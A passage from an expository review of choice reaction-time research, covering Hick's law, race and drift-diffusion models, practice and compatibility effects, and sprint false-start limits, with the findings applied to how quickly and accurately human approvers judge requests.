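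The chance that one wrong accumulator wins falls off roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. Each time the number of rivals doubles, the threshold therefore has to go up by about the same amount to keep the errors level. That is a logarithm. Usher and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the proportion of correct responses,

P ≈ [erf(√(*h*/2))]ⁿ⁻¹,

where *h* is the height of the threshold and erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve that approaches 1 as *h* grows. They then show that a threshold of *h* = 2.4 + 2 log₂ *n* keeps accuracy at about 96% for anything from two to ten alternatives.

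With two alternatives, the rule sets the threshold *h* at 4.4, and the formula gives 96% accuracy. With eight alternatives, the same threshold would give 77%, so the rule raises it to 8.4, which brings accuracy back to about 97%. The model's average response time is close to *h*, so responses take nearly twice as long.

Hick's procedure fits this account well. He used times only from blocks that followed an errorless one, so he was in effect adjusting his caution to each number of lamps until the errors went away. The model also implies that response times should stop following the logarithm of the number of alternatives if people let their errors rise as the alternatives multiply. In later experiments, Hick found that when he hurried and made mistakes, the information he gained fell in proportion to the time he saved. Usher and colleagues show that the information a person extracts also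 grows linearly with time in the race model, at least over short times.

The race model explains the shape of the curve but not its steepness. Its units of time are arbitrary, so something else must explain the 150 ms per bit, such as how clear the signals are. The model also assumes that every wrong alternative is equally unlike the right one. Usher and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue of most experiments, since a 4 may look more like a 9 than like a 7.

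Other models of the same family also produce the logarithm, which suggests that it does not depend on the details. *The time course of perceptual choice*, an earlier paper by Usher and McClelland, adds leakage, so that old evidence fades, and competition between the accumulators. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* works out the best thresholds for someone who is penalized for both time taken and mistakes. These thresholds again give RT = *a* + *b* log *n*, but both *a* and *b* change with the ratio between the two penalties. If that is right, the extra time per bit depends partly on how careful a person decides to be.

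Eye movements provide some direct evidence about the mechanism. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, people took about 37 ms longer to start moving their eyes when they had to choose between two ring-shaped targets than when there was only one. Of the several explanations the researchers compared, the data clearly favoured the one in which the alternatives inhibit each other while they accumulate. Another was that each alternative starts from a lower level when there are more of them, and so has further to climb. People chose freely between the targets and neither was wrong, so the result may not carry over to tasks with a correct answer.

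#### Looking up the answer in memory

The third explanation is that people in these experiments need time to remember which response goes with which signal. In the model that Schneider and Anderson proposed in 2011, each pairing is an item in memory, and the items interfere with one another, so the right one takes longer to retrieve when there are more pairings. A pairing is also easier to retrieve if the person has used it often or recently.

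This last point exposes a flaw in nearly all of the classic experiments. With two equally likely lamps, each lamp comes on every second trial on average, and with ten, every tenth. Adding lamps therefore makes each pairing come up less often and after a longer gap, which might slow people down even if the number of lamps itself did not.

van ‘t Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, separated the two. She had 24 people classify colours and shapes by pressing keys, with four alternatives in one half of the session and six in the other. Two of the signals in each half were "probes", which appeared equally often, and after equally long gaps, whether there were four alternatives or six. The remaining signals became rarer with six alternatives, as they do in an ordinary experiment.

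Going from four alternatives to six added 150 ms for the ordinary signals and 52 ms for the probes. Roughly two thirds of the slowing for ordinary signals therefore came from signals becoming rarer and less recent. The remaining third was statistically significant, but only narrowly, with a standard error of 22 ms.

Averaged over both kinds of signal, responses were 101 ms slower with six alternatives than with four. Going from four to six adds 0.58 bits, which at Hick's 156 ms per bit would add 91 ms, so the average reproduces the classic effect quite well.

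Most of the effect of recency came from immediate repeats. People responded 190 ms faster when a signal was the same as the one just before it than when they had last seen it two trials earlier. Each additional trial since the signal last appeared slowed responses by only about 8 ms, and only in the half of the session with six alternatives. Frequency had a separate effect in that half, where people answered the common signals 96 ms faster than the rare ones.

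Repeats become less common as alternatives are added. With two equally likely lamps, half of all trials repeat the previous one, and with ten, a tenth do. If a repeat always saved 190 ms, the loss of repeats alone would add 76 ms between two lamps and ten. The whole difference is 292 ms by Hick's formula, so repeats would account for roughly a quarter of it. An older experiment by Kornblum, which van 't Wout describes, suggests a larger role. When Kornblum varied the share of repeats separately from the number of alternatives, times rose with the number of alternatives only if repeats were common.

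Practice quickly reduced the delay caused by the two extra alternatives, from 137 to 78 ms over a session of about 50 minutes. For the probes, the delay fell from 99 to 27 ms and was no longer statistically significant in the last two thirds of the session. With only 24 people, that is weak evidence that the delay had disappeared. Hyman's subjects were still slower with more lights after 15,000 responses.

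Van 't Wout's results fit a memory explanation, and she notes that it isn't obvious how the race model would produce effects of frequency and recency. It seems possible, since an accumulator for a common signal could start closer to its threshold. Against the memory explanation, she cites work by Brown, Steyvers and Wagenmakers in which people slowed with more alternatives even though memory load stayed the same.

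The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same delay. A person who sees a lamp has to gather enough evidence about which lamp it is and then find the right key, and adding lamps makes both jobs harder. Of the three explanations, a fixed rate of information has fared worst. The figure of 150 ms per bit changes with people's caution, the mix of signals and the amount of practice, so it is not a constant of the nervous system.

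### Is it the signals or the responses?

In Hick's experiment, every lamp had its own key, so the slowing could come from uncertainty about which signal will appear or about which response will be needed. These uncertainties can differ greatly for approvals, where there may be thousands of different requests but only two answers.

Giving several signals the same response separates uncertainty about the signal from uncertainty about the response. If eight lamps share two keys, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about the signal and 1 bit about the response. Wifall, Hazeltine and Mordkoff (2015), in *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance*, reproduced the law with a new set of signals, then estimated the two contributions separately. They found that uncertainty about the response accounted for most of the effect. Their conclusion is for visual signals with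 spoken answers, the arrangement Hyman used, and may not hold for other kinds of task.

*A model of the uncertainty effects in choice reaction time* reports two experiments suggesting that choosing which body part to move, such as one finger rather than another, contributes substantially to the slowing. For decades, psychologists had attributed the slowing mainly to working out which response belongs to the signal.

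If the slowdown depends mostly on the number of possible responses, an approver with two buttons faces only about one bit of relevant uncertainty, however varied the requests are. Going from one known response to two should then add roughly 100 to 150 ms. Varied requests still add time, but mostly through reading and judging them, which Hick's law does not cover.

### Two-choice times in a large modern sample

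Hick's 247 ms for two lamps came from one very practised man. The best modern figure for ordinary people comes from a second test that the New Zealand volunteers took on the same day as their simple reaction test. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) analysed the results of 1,466 adults aged 18 to 65.

The screen showed one letter at a time for 200 ms, to the left or right of the centre. The letter was a P or an F, in blue or orange. Right-handed people pressed the left mouse button for a blue P, which appeared on 40% of trials, and the right button for the other three combinations, each of which appeared on 20%. The gap between letters started at 2.5 seconds. It shrank by 3% after every two correct answers in a row and grew by 3% after each mistake, which kept everybody under some pressure. There were 20 practice trials and 140 scored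 ones.

The average time was 550 ms, or 532 ms after subtracting 18 ms of equipment delay. This is 319 ms more than the same people needed to react to a single known signal. People pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. A separate group of 178 Californians, tested the same way, averaged 546 ms.

| Age group | Average choice time | Corrected for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 472 ms | 454 ms |
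| 39–45 | 541 ms | 523 ms |
| 59–65 | 590 ms | 572 ms |

Choice reactions slow much more with age than simple ones do. Choice times rose by 2.8 ms per year of age, about five times the 0.55 ms per year for the same volunteers in the simple test. More than 80% of the increase was in what Woods and colleagues call central processing time, which is the choice time minus the simple time. It rose from 262 ms in the youngest group to 355 ms in the oldest. This is Donders's subtraction again, with the same weakness, but the increase is large enough that the method is unlikely to have created it.

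Woods and colleagues conclude that ageing mainly delays selecting and producing a response, and has little effect on telling signals apart. The three letters that called for the right button were equally common, but people took 573 to 577 ms to respond to the two that shared a colour or a shape with the blue P, and 527 ms to respond to the orange F, which shared neither. The extra time for the similar letters was no greater in older volunteers than in young ones.

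Counting in bits also doesn't account for the effect of look-alikes. The orange F and the orange P were equally rare and needed the same button, so they carried the same number of bits, but people took 46 ms longer to respond to the orange P. For an approver, a bad request that closely resembles a good one is harder to recognize than its rarity alone would suggest.

Other large studies that Woods and colleagues list have averages from 475 to 801 ms, with slowing of 2.0 to 3.4 ms per year of age. The tasks differ a great deal, and some have four buttons. The 150 people tested on both a PC and a purpose-built box were 18 ms slower on the PC in a simple test but 81 ms faster on it in a choice test (475 ms against 556 ms). The equipment can't explain a difference that changes direction, so the choice tests on the two devices must have made different demands.

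None of these averages is near Hick's 247 ms, but the tasks were different. Hick's lamps were easy to tell apart, he had practised for thousands of trials, and each key lay directly under a finger. The New Zealand volunteers had to combine colour and shape and remember an arbitrary rule after 20 attempts. Their task is closer to an approval, but it can't be used to show how fast a person could possibly respond, partly because the researchers ignored any response within 250 ms of the letter. Hick's average for two lamps would have counted as a miss.

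## When does adding alternatives cost little or nothing?

Some experiments have found slopes much shallower than Hick's and Hyman's, which were about 150 ms per bit, and some have found no slope at all. Most of these exceptions involve either a signal that points directly to its response or a very long period of practice.

### Signals that point to their own response

Stimulus-response compatibility is how directly a signal indicates its response. With two lights above two keys, compatibility is high if people press the key below the light that comes on, and lower if they press the opposite key. They respond more slowly in the second case, although the difference shrinks with practice.

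In a pilot experiment in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, six people aged 25 to 30 reached for whichever button a green light marked, with 0, 1 or 3 bits of uncertainty about which it would be. Their reaction times rose by 31 ms per bit, close to the 27 ms per bit that an earlier review found across nine studies. When they had to reach for the button opposite the lit one, their reaction times rose by 68 ms per bit. At these rates, going from two buttons to eight added about 62 ms when they reached for the lit button and 136 ms when they reached for the opposite one.

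In 1959 Alfred Leonard made the link between signal and response even more direct. According to Liu and colleagues, his subjects rested their fingers on keys and pressed whichever one they felt vibrate. Frith and Done, in *Routes to action in reaction time tasks*, report that responses of this kind are no faster with two possible keys than with eight.

Extra alternatives apparently add little or no delay only when the vibration is easy to feel. *Effects of stimulus-response uncertainty on saccades to near-threshold targets* (Kveraga and Hughes, 2005) cites a 1982 study by ten Hoopen and colleagues in which the number of alternatives clearly affected reaction time when the vibrations were weak and low-frequency. Perhaps people are less sure which finger a faint vibration came from, and each extra finger adds another possible mistake. The race model predicts slower responses under just those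 conditions.

Reading numerals aloud is another well-known exception. G. H. Mowbray found that people named a numeral about equally fast however many different numerals might appear. *Predicting Human Performance IV* (Teichner and Krebs, 1972) pooled 59 studies in which young adults responded to simple visual signals. Among people with little practice, the time to name a digit did not depend on the number of possible digits. Response time did rise with the number of alternatives when people pressed a key for each digit or light, or named a light's position. Pressing the key for a light was fastest with up to four alternatives, and naming digits was fastest with five or more.

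Adults have been naming digits since childhood, so compatibility might simply be practice from before the experiment. Morin and Forrin tested this in 1965 on first and third graders, expecting a smaller slope in the older children. Both groups had a slope of nearly zero. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the children's times varied a great deal and, as Teichner and Krebs point out, school grade may be a poor measure of practice.

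Reaching for things can also be an exception to the law. In *Visually guided, aimed movements can be unaffected by stimulus–response uncertainty*, Wright, Marino and colleagues (2007) found cases in which hand movements towards a visible target took no longer to start when there were more possible targets. Reaching for a target and pressing the key for a light are both responses to a position, but only the key press requires knowing which finger belongs to which light.

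### Eye movements

The eyes jump in quick movements called saccades. Kveraga, Boucher and Hughes (2002), in *Saccades operate in violation of Hick's Law*, compared three ways of responding to a target that could appear in various places. People looked at the target, looked away from it, or pressed a key with the finger assigned to its position. The number of possible positions had no effect on how soon people started looking at the target. People were slower to look away or press a key when there were more possible positions, as Hick's law predicts.

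People used the same eye muscles to look at the target and to look away from it, so using the eyes can't be enough to avoid the delay from added alternatives. Avoiding it seems to depend on the response being the most direct one available. That would also explain why choosing between two rings delayed eye movements by about 37 ms in the previous section's experiment. There, people had to decide which of two targets to look at, whereas in Kveraga's task the target itself determined where to look.

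Later work mostly supports the exception. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2004), in *Smooth pursuit under stimulus-response uncertainty does not follow Hick's law*, found no effect of uncertainty when people followed a moving target with their eyes. *Cross-modal Action Complexity* studied eye and hand responses made together and found no strong effect on eye movements, but it compared different groups of people, which is a less sensitive test. *An anti-Hick's effect in monkey and human saccade reaction times* reports the opposite of Hick's law.

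### Long practice

In 1959 Mowbray and Rhoades reported on a subject who had practised for six months at pressing keys in response to lights, with two alternatives and with four. After 45,000 trials, the subject responded as fast with four alternatives as with two.

Seibel (1962) used far more alternatives. People learned to respond to either 31 or 1,023 patterns, the numbers that five and ten lamps can make if at least one is lit, so the two sets carry about 5 and 10 bits. After more than 75,000 trials, response times for the two sets were almost the same, whereas Hick's 156 ms per bit predicts a difference of about 780 ms. Knight and Dagnall (1967) found a smaller change over two months of practice, from 73 to 23 ms per bit. At 23 ms per bit, going from two alternatives to eight adds 46 ms instead of 146 ms.

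But both Hyman and Hale still found a sizeable effect of the number of alternatives after long practice (5,000 trials in Hale's study). Van 't Wout calls the evidence on practice inconclusive.

The British psychologist Alan Welford doubted the practice results. According to Teichner and Krebs, he objected that most studies that varied both practice and the number of alternatives had not properly controlled how many times people responded to each signal. Suppose someone does 40,000 trials with two lights and 40,000 with four. Each light comes up 20,000 times in the first condition but only 10,000 in the second. Doubling the four-light trials would even this out, but then reaction times in that condition might catch up partly because the person has spent longer on it. Either way, the two conditions differ in practice as well as in the number of alternatives.

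#### Predicting the effect of practice

Teichner and Krebs fitted equations to their pooled data to show how practice and the number of alternatives combine. For pressing the key that matches a light, the predicted time in seconds is

RT = (0.14 + 0.19 log₂ *N*) − (0.001 + 0.017 log₂ *N*) × log₁₀ *T*,

where *N* is the number of alternatives and *T* the number of trials a person has done. The first bracket is the time at the start of practice. The second is the time saved with every tenfold increase in practice, and it grows with the number of alternatives, so the slope gets shallower. For eight lights after 1,000 trials, the formula gives 0.71 − 0.052 × 3, or 554 ms.

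For pressing the key that matches a digit, the equation has the same form but larger numbers:

RT = (0.295 + 0.425 log₂ *N*) − (0.029 + 0.07 log₂ *N*) × log₁₀ *T*.

The table gives the predictions of both equations.

| Trials so far | 2 lights | 8 lights | 2 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 294 ms | 606 ms | 522 ms | 1,092 ms |
| 1,000 | 276 ms | 554 ms | 423 ms | 853 ms |
| 10,000 | 258 ms | 502 ms | 324 ms | 614 ms |
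| 100,000 | 240 ms | 450 ms | 225 ms | 375 ms |

People respond much more slowly to digits than to lights at first, but improve much more with practice. Teichner and Krebs attribute this to translation: someone who sees a 3 has to convert the numeral into a position before pressing a key, while a light already marks a position. Practice mostly speeds up the translation. They estimate that, with four alternatives, translation no longer adds any time after about 56,000 trials.

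They checked the light equation against Hick's own times, which they had not used to derive it. With *T* set at 8,000, roughly the amount of practice Hick had done, the equation came within 30 ms of all his averages. They call this "probably incredibly good luck", since Hick's data came from one person.

The equations are less trustworthy for very long practice. In the last row of the table, they predict faster responses to two digits than to two lights, which is hard to believe if digits require an extra step. That row also goes beyond the data, because the most practised subjects in the pool had done about 63,000 trials.

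The equation implies that the number of alternatives stops mattering after a little over a million trials for digits and about 150 billion for lights. After 45,000 trials, it still predicts responses to be 111 ms slower with four lights than with two, but Mowbray and Rhoades found no difference. Either their subject was exceptional or the effect of adding alternatives shrinks faster late in practice than the equation predicts.

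Seibel's data might have helped to settle this, but his times were far shorter than those in other studies, even those for two choices. Teichner and Krebs attributed this to a constant error, or perhaps a more sensitive instrument, and added 220 ms to all of his results before fitting their line. That correction is about as large as a whole simple reaction time, so the heavily practised end of the line is very uncertain.

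Practice clearly makes the slope shallower. The evidence that it can remove the slope altogether comes from very few, very highly trained people.

### Hick's law in interface design

Designers often cite Hick's law as a reason to give users fewer choices, or to sort choices into categories instead of showing them all at once. Liu and colleagues argue that it supports neither piece of advice.

They use the example of a website that sells 32 cars. If Hick's law described the time to choose one, a single page with all 32 would take *a* + 5*b*, where *a* is the fixed part of the reaction time and *b* is the time added per bit. Four pages of eight cars in random order would take 2.5*a* + 7.5*b*, because each page takes *a* + 3*b* and a person has to look through 2.5 pages on average. Sorting the cars by colour would take 2*a* + 5*b*, because the person chooses a colour (*a* + 2*b*) and then a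 car (*a* + 3*b*). With *a* at 200 ms and *b* at 150 ms, the three designs take 950, 1,625 and 1,150 ms. The single page is the fastest, which is the opposite of what designers usually conclude.

Liu and colleagues don't recommend putting everything on one page. They argue that choosing a car isn't a choice reaction, because the person has to look at the cars and compare them. The time for that probably grows much faster than a logarithm. It grows in proportion to the number of items if people check them one by one, and roughly with the square of that number if they compare every pair. Sorting the items into categories then saves time, for reasons unrelated to Hick's law.

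A logarithmic curve can come from searching rather than from Hick's law. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical menu can rule out a large part of the list at each step, so the search time grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Hick's subjects did not have to search, because they already knew which key went with each lamp.

Liu and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen. Reaction time, measured up to the first movement of the finger or pointer, rose by 32 ms per bit when people touched the command with a set finger, 8 ms per bit when they used one of several fingers, and 4 ms per bit when they moved a mouse pointer to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers can usually treat reaction time as constant.

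That conclusion seems right for highlighted commands, where the screen shows people what to select. Liu and colleagues go further and say that practically every interface task has very high compatibility, but approvals are a counterexample. A request to delete a folder doesn't highlight the "approve" or "refuse" button, so the person has to work out which one to select.

### What is left when the slope is gone

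A flat slope means that people respond as quickly with eight alternatives as with two. In most of these tasks, they still respond more slowly with two alternatives than with one.

Simple reactions to a vibrating key are much faster than choice reactions, even though eight choices are no slower than two. People might anticipate the vibration when they know which finger will feel it, so Frith and Done varied how likely it was to come at a particular moment. Making it likelier sped up simple and choice reactions equally, which suggests that anticipation doesn't explain the gap. Frith and Done proposed that simple reactions use a faster route, because the person can choose the response in advance and doesn't have to identify the signal.

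Naming digits shows the same gap. In *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005), people named digits they saw and repeated digits they heard. Increasing the number of possible digits, up to eight, did not slow them down, but they were faster when they knew the digit in advance. In the 2004 study of eye tracking, people also followed a target with a joystick. They took longer to respond with two possible directions than with one known direction, but adding more directions did not significantly increase their times.

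Eye movements are the only clear case in which choice reactions are as fast as simple ones. Berryhill and colleagues report equal speeds both for looking at a target and for following one.

Long practice did not make choice reactions with the hands as fast as simple reactions in any of the experiments described here. Mowbray and Rhoades's subject got four-choice reactions down only to the speed of two-choice reactions. Teichner and Krebs end all their digit lines at a minimum of 200 ms, about the speed of a simple reaction, but they say they chose this limit arbitrarily. Their light equation gives 240 ms for two lights after 100,000 trials, compared with 135 ms for one. That difference is probably too large, because the 135 ms is extrapolated and well below the 200 ms that young adults average in calibrated tests. Using 200 ms instead would leave a difference of about 40 ms.

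With only two buttons, the number of alternatives adds little to an approver's response time. A third button, such as "ask for more information", would raise the uncertainty from 1 bit to 1.58 bits if all three answers were equally likely. That would add about 18 ms at the compatible pilot task's rate of 31 ms per bit, or about 90 ms at Hick's rate.

The gap between one alternative and two matters more. If Frith and Done are right, practice can't remove it from an approval, because an approver has to identify the request before answering. Answering with the eyes probably wouldn't help either. People are quick to look at a target that has just appeared, but an approver would have to decide which button to look at. That is closer to looking away from a target, where Hick's law still held.

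## Can people go faster by anticipating or by accepting errors?

Besides practicing, people can respond faster by preparing for the moment a signal is due or by answering before they are sure. Both can make responses very fast, but below a certain time the response no longer depends on the signal.

### Anticipating the signal

If a light always comes on exactly one second after a warning tone, people can be fully ready at that moment and still wait for the light before pressing. They can also start pressing slightly before the light is due, so that the press and the light coincide. The measured reaction time would then be zero, or negative if the press came first.

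A press begun before the signal isn't a response to it, because the person would have pressed even if no signal had come. Anticipating when a signal will come can't help someone choose between responses either, because they still don't know which signal it will be.

Even in an experiment with varied waits, some people press too early far more often than others. Woods and colleagues counted 3.2% of all presses as false alarms. About half of the volunteers had fewer than 2%, but one in eighteen had more than 10%. Those with more false alarms also missed more targets, though the scoring probably explains much of this, because a press 50 ms after the target counts as a false alarm and the target then counts as missed unless the person presses again.

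### The 100 ms rule in sprinting

Sprinters have a strong reason to anticipate the gun, and athletics has a rule to stop them. Sensors in the starting blocks measure the time from the gun to the runner's push. According to Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), an extract from the UK rule book, a time below 0.100 seconds sets off a sound in the starter's headphones. The starter recalls the runners and checks the data to confirm who was responsible. The Independent reported that a single false start still meant disqualification at the 2025 World Championships in Tokyo.

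The starting procedure makes the gun hard to predict. No rule fixes the time between "Set" and the shot. The starter fires once all the runners are still, so the wait varies, much as it does in a laboratory. The rules also cover the "rolling start", in which a runner is already moving smoothly when the gun goes off. This is a false start if the starter is sure that the movement began before the shot, even if the runner's hands and feet had not moved.

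The 100 ms limit dates from the 1990s and rests partly on a 1990 study by Mero and Komi. *On Devon Allen's Disqualification at the 2022 World Track and Field Championships* (Fiore, Schifano and Yan, 2025) describes that study as limited data from Finnish national-level athletes. Pain and Hibbs tested the limit in *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time* (2007), and five of their nine athletes averaged less than 100 ms in at least one condition. Ishikawa, Komi and Salmi also found times below 100 ms in 2009.

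Those results fit the physiological estimate of about 114 ms for the shortest route from eye to finger. Sound activates the brain about 34 ms sooner than light, so the estimate for a starting gun is about 80 ms, plus a little for the longer nerves to the legs.

Studies of race results have often recommended a higher limit instead, because few sprinters come close to 100 ms in competition. But sprinters seem to wait a little longer when the penalty for a false start is harsher, so race results can't show how fast they could react. Fiore and colleagues report 18 false starts by men at each of the 2007 and 2009 World Championships, when the rules allowed a warning, and six in 2011, when a false start meant automatic disqualification. They also cite Haugen and colleagues, who found faster reactions under the more lenient rules.

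Equipment also affects the measured times. Starting blocks register a reaction only when the force on them passes a threshold, and simple systems can register it up to 26 ms later than more sophisticated ones. *On the apparent decrease in Olympic sprinter reaction times* attributes the fall in these times to manufacturers lowering the thresholds, not to better training. A fixed limit of 100 ms is therefore stricter on some equipment than on others.

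### Devon Allen's false start

At the 2022 World Championships in Eugene, Oregon, the American hurdler Devon Allen reacted in 0.123 seconds in his heat and 0.101 in his semi-final. In the final he reacted in 0.099 seconds, and officials disqualified him because that was a thousandth of a second under the allowed minimum. "I know I didn't react until I heard the gun," he told reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eagles’ Devon Allen disqualified from 110 meter hurdles* (2022).

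To test whether the timing at that meeting was unusual, Fiore and colleagues compared athletes' reaction times in Eugene with their times at the 2019 and 2023 World Championships and at national championships in 2022. Using the same athletes was meant to cancel out differences in ability. The Eugene times were faster in every comparison, for both men and women, by more than chance could plausibly explain. Eight leading American men had raced on the same track at their national championships a few weeks earlier, and all eight reacted faster at the World Championships.

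The median reaction time in the men's short sprints and hurdles was 129 ms in 2022, compared with 156 ms in an analysis of championships from 1999 to 2014. If the equipment caused the whole difference, Allen's 99 ms would correspond to about 126 ms on the older systems. Fiore and colleagues don't claim that the equipment malfunctioned, and their comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from the equipment rather than something else peculiar to that meeting.

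They also fitted a smooth curve to times from the semi-finals and finals of World Championships since 1999 to estimate how often men would record very short times.

| Recorded time | Frequency with 2022 included | Frequency with 2022 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 ms | 1 start in 362 | 1 start in 515 |
| Under 90 ms | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,800 |
| Under 80 ms | about 1 in 14,600 | about 1 in 18,800 |

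A championship has 64 such starts, because the 100 metres and the hurdles each have three semi-finals and a final, with eight runners in each race. A reaction time under 100 ms would therefore occur about once in six championships. Fiore and colleagues suggest that officials could consider a limit of 80 ms.

The curve shows how often such times occur, but not whether the runners were reacting to the gun. The data include times from disqualified runners, some of whom may have been guessing. The evidence for a lower limit comes more from the laboratory tests, where experimenters can control when the signal comes.

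Until May 2023, a runner charged with a false start by a certified timing system could not run "under protest" unless the system was obviously wrong. Athletics Ireland's *World Athletics Rule Changes 2023* (2023) explains that the start referee may now allow it when the reaction time is close to the limit and the evidence needs further study. According to World Athletics, any movement may hardly be visible in such cases. The limit stayed at 100 ms. For these protest runs, the UK rules for 2026 to 2028 still use "shall not" be allowed, while the 2023 text uses "should not".

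### What Hick's subjects gained by hurrying

People who hurry in a choice task can give the wrong response as well as make a false start. In his second experiment, Hick had subjects respond faster than they could without mistakes, and in one run 70% of the responses were wrong. Comparing a run like that with an error-free one requires a measure that accounts for both speed and mistakes.

Hick used transmitted information, which is the amount of uncertainty about the signal that the response removes. With ten equally likely lamps, an observer who can see only the key presses starts with 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which lamp lit up. Each press removes all of that uncertainty if the subject never makes a mistake, and none of it if the subject presses keys at random.

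When 70% of presses are wrong, the information each press transmits depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the other nine keys, the lamp matching the pressed key has a 30% chance of being the correct one, and each of the others has about an 8% chance. That leaves 3.10 bits of uncertainty, so the press has transmitted only 0.22 bits. If the mistakes are split evenly between two keys, such as those on either side of the correct one, only 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain, and the press has transmitted 1.74 bits. A subject who is usually wrong may therefore still be responding to the signal.

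Hick found that the information gained fell roughly in proportion to the time saved. In the second case, 1.74 bits is what an error-free subject would gain from 3.3 equally likely lamps. His formula gives about 330 ms for that many lamps and 539 ms for all ten. By this measure, hurrying shortened his subjects' reaction times but did not increase the rate at which they gained information.

### The drift-diffusion model

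People make more errors when they respond faster on the same task, an effect called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first evidence of it in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied with response time. The explanation that most psychologists now accept came from statistics. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald showed how an inspector could decide whether to reject a batch of goods by testing items one at a time and stopping once the evidence was strong enough. Stone applied the same idea to reaction times in 1960.

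The best-known model of this kind is the drift-diffusion model. Like the race model of Hick's law, it assumes that people add up noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. For two alternatives it uses a single running total, which starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer. The total drifts towards the correct boundary but also varies at random, and the person responds when it reaches either boundary.

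Three quantities determine what happens:

- The drift *v* is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct boundary. Clear signals have a high drift.
- The threshold *a* is the distance between the boundaries. Cautious people set it wider.
- The noise *s* is the strength of the random wandering.

The proportion of errors and the mean decision time are then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(*av*/*s*²))

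mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*av*/2*s*²)

where exp is the exponential function and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The first part of the second formula, *a*/2*v*, is the time the total would take to reach the correct boundary if there were no noise. Noise shortens the average because it sometimes carries the total to a boundary early, including the wrong one.

If *v* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.1, with time in seconds, then *av*/*s*² is 2 and the error rate is 1/(1 + 7.39), or 12%. The decision would take 250 ms without noise, and multiplying by tanh(1), which is 0.76, gives 190 ms with noise. Doubling the threshold to 0.2 cuts errors to 2% but lengthens the decision to 482 ms. The table also includes a hastier and a more careful person, and shows how much information each person transmits about two equally likely signals.

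| Threshold *a* | Errors | Mean decision time | Information transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 58 ms | 0.16 bits |
| 0.1 | 12% | 190 ms | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | 2% | 482 ms | 0.87 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 746 ms | 0.98 bits |

These are decision times only. Seeing the signal and moving the finger add at least about 110 ms, which brings the totals for the two middle rows to about 300 and 590 ms.

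Between the first two rows, information grows almost in proportion to time, much as Hick found. After that, each extra tenth of a second adds less information. Responses in the fourth row take 264 ms longer than those in the third, but the error rate is less than two percentage points lower.

A clearer signal helps much more than hurrying. If the drift doubles to 0.4, a threshold of 0.1 keeps errors at 2% and cuts decision time from 482 ms to 121 ms, because decision time at a fixed error rate is inversely proportional to the square of the drift. In this model, making a request easier to judge shortens an approval without adding mistakes, while telling the approver to hurry saves time only by adding them.

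#### How cautious should a person be?

Most experiments ask people to be both fast and accurate, but the psychologist Ward Edwards pointed out that these instructions contradict each other. People therefore have to choose their own threshold. One sensible goal is to get as many correct answers as possible per minute, in which case the best threshold depends on the time between decisions.

With the numbers above, suppose that perception, movement and the wait for the next signal take 1 second in total. A threshold of 0.1 then gives an average of 0.88 correct answers every 1.19 seconds, or 44 a minute. A threshold of 0.2 gives 0.98 every 1.48 seconds, or 40 a minute, so the lower threshold produces more correct answers. If the total is 5 seconds instead, the higher threshold produces slightly more. Heitz describes experiments in which people became more careful when experimenters lengthened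 the gap between a response and the next trial, although some needed about 20 trials to adjust and others did not change at all.

The calculation counts a wrong answer only as a missed point. If a wrong approval can do lasting damage, the best threshold is higher, no matter how quickly requests come in.

#### Expecting one answer

In the model, someone who expects to approve because most requests are fine can start the running total closer to the "approve" boundary. With *v* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.1, suppose the total starts three quarters of the way towards "approve" instead of halfway.

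| Request | Errors, starting halfway | Time, starting halfway | Errors, expecting "approve" | Time, expecting "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be approved | 12% | 190 ms | 3% | 109 ms |
| Should be refused | 12% | 190 ms | 36% | 197 ms |

If one request in ten is bad, a person who expects "approve" responds in 118 ms on average and makes errors on 6% of requests. They are faster and more accurate overall than someone without that expectation, but they let through three times as many bad requests.

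### Fast guesses

A person in a hurry can guess on some trials and answer properly on the rest, without lowering a threshold. In 1966 Ollman proposed that the whole trade-off between speed and accuracy might work like this, with people going faster by guessing more often.

Suppose a guess takes 200 ms and is right half the time, while a considered answer takes 400 ms and is always right. Someone who guesses on half the trials will average 300 ms and 75% correct. No response in this example took 300 ms, so the averages don't show that people can be fairly accurate in that time.

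Yellott tested Ollman's theory in 1971 with a simple colour choice and a series of time limits. He estimated how long guesses and considered answers took under each limit, and both times changed little from one limit to the next, as the theory predicts. But the task may have been so easy that people could meet the tighter limits only by guessing.

A year later, Swensson asked people which of two tilted rectangles was longer and sorted the trials into likely guesses and likely considered answers. When the difference was easy to see, people either guessed or answered with high accuracy. When it was hard to see, even their considered answers were less accurate if they came sooner. In 1973 Reed stopped people from guessing early by letting them respond only when the display disappeared, at a moment they couldn't predict. Accuracy still varied with the time taken.

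Guessing therefore can't account for the whole trade-off, but it does happen, and it makes short average times hard to interpret. The problem is worse when one answer is much more common. If 95% of requests are good, a person who always presses "approve" is right 95% of the time without reading anything.

### When does accuracy first rise above chance?

Experimenters find the shortest time in which a signal can influence a choice by forcing people to respond too early and measuring their accuracy. In the deadline method, people must respond within a time limit that stays the same for a whole block of trials. In the response-signal method, they must answer as soon as they get a cue, whose timing varies from trial to trial. A study that used both methods with the same people found similar results, though accuracy was slightly lower with the cue, perhaps because people had to watch for it as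 well as the signal.

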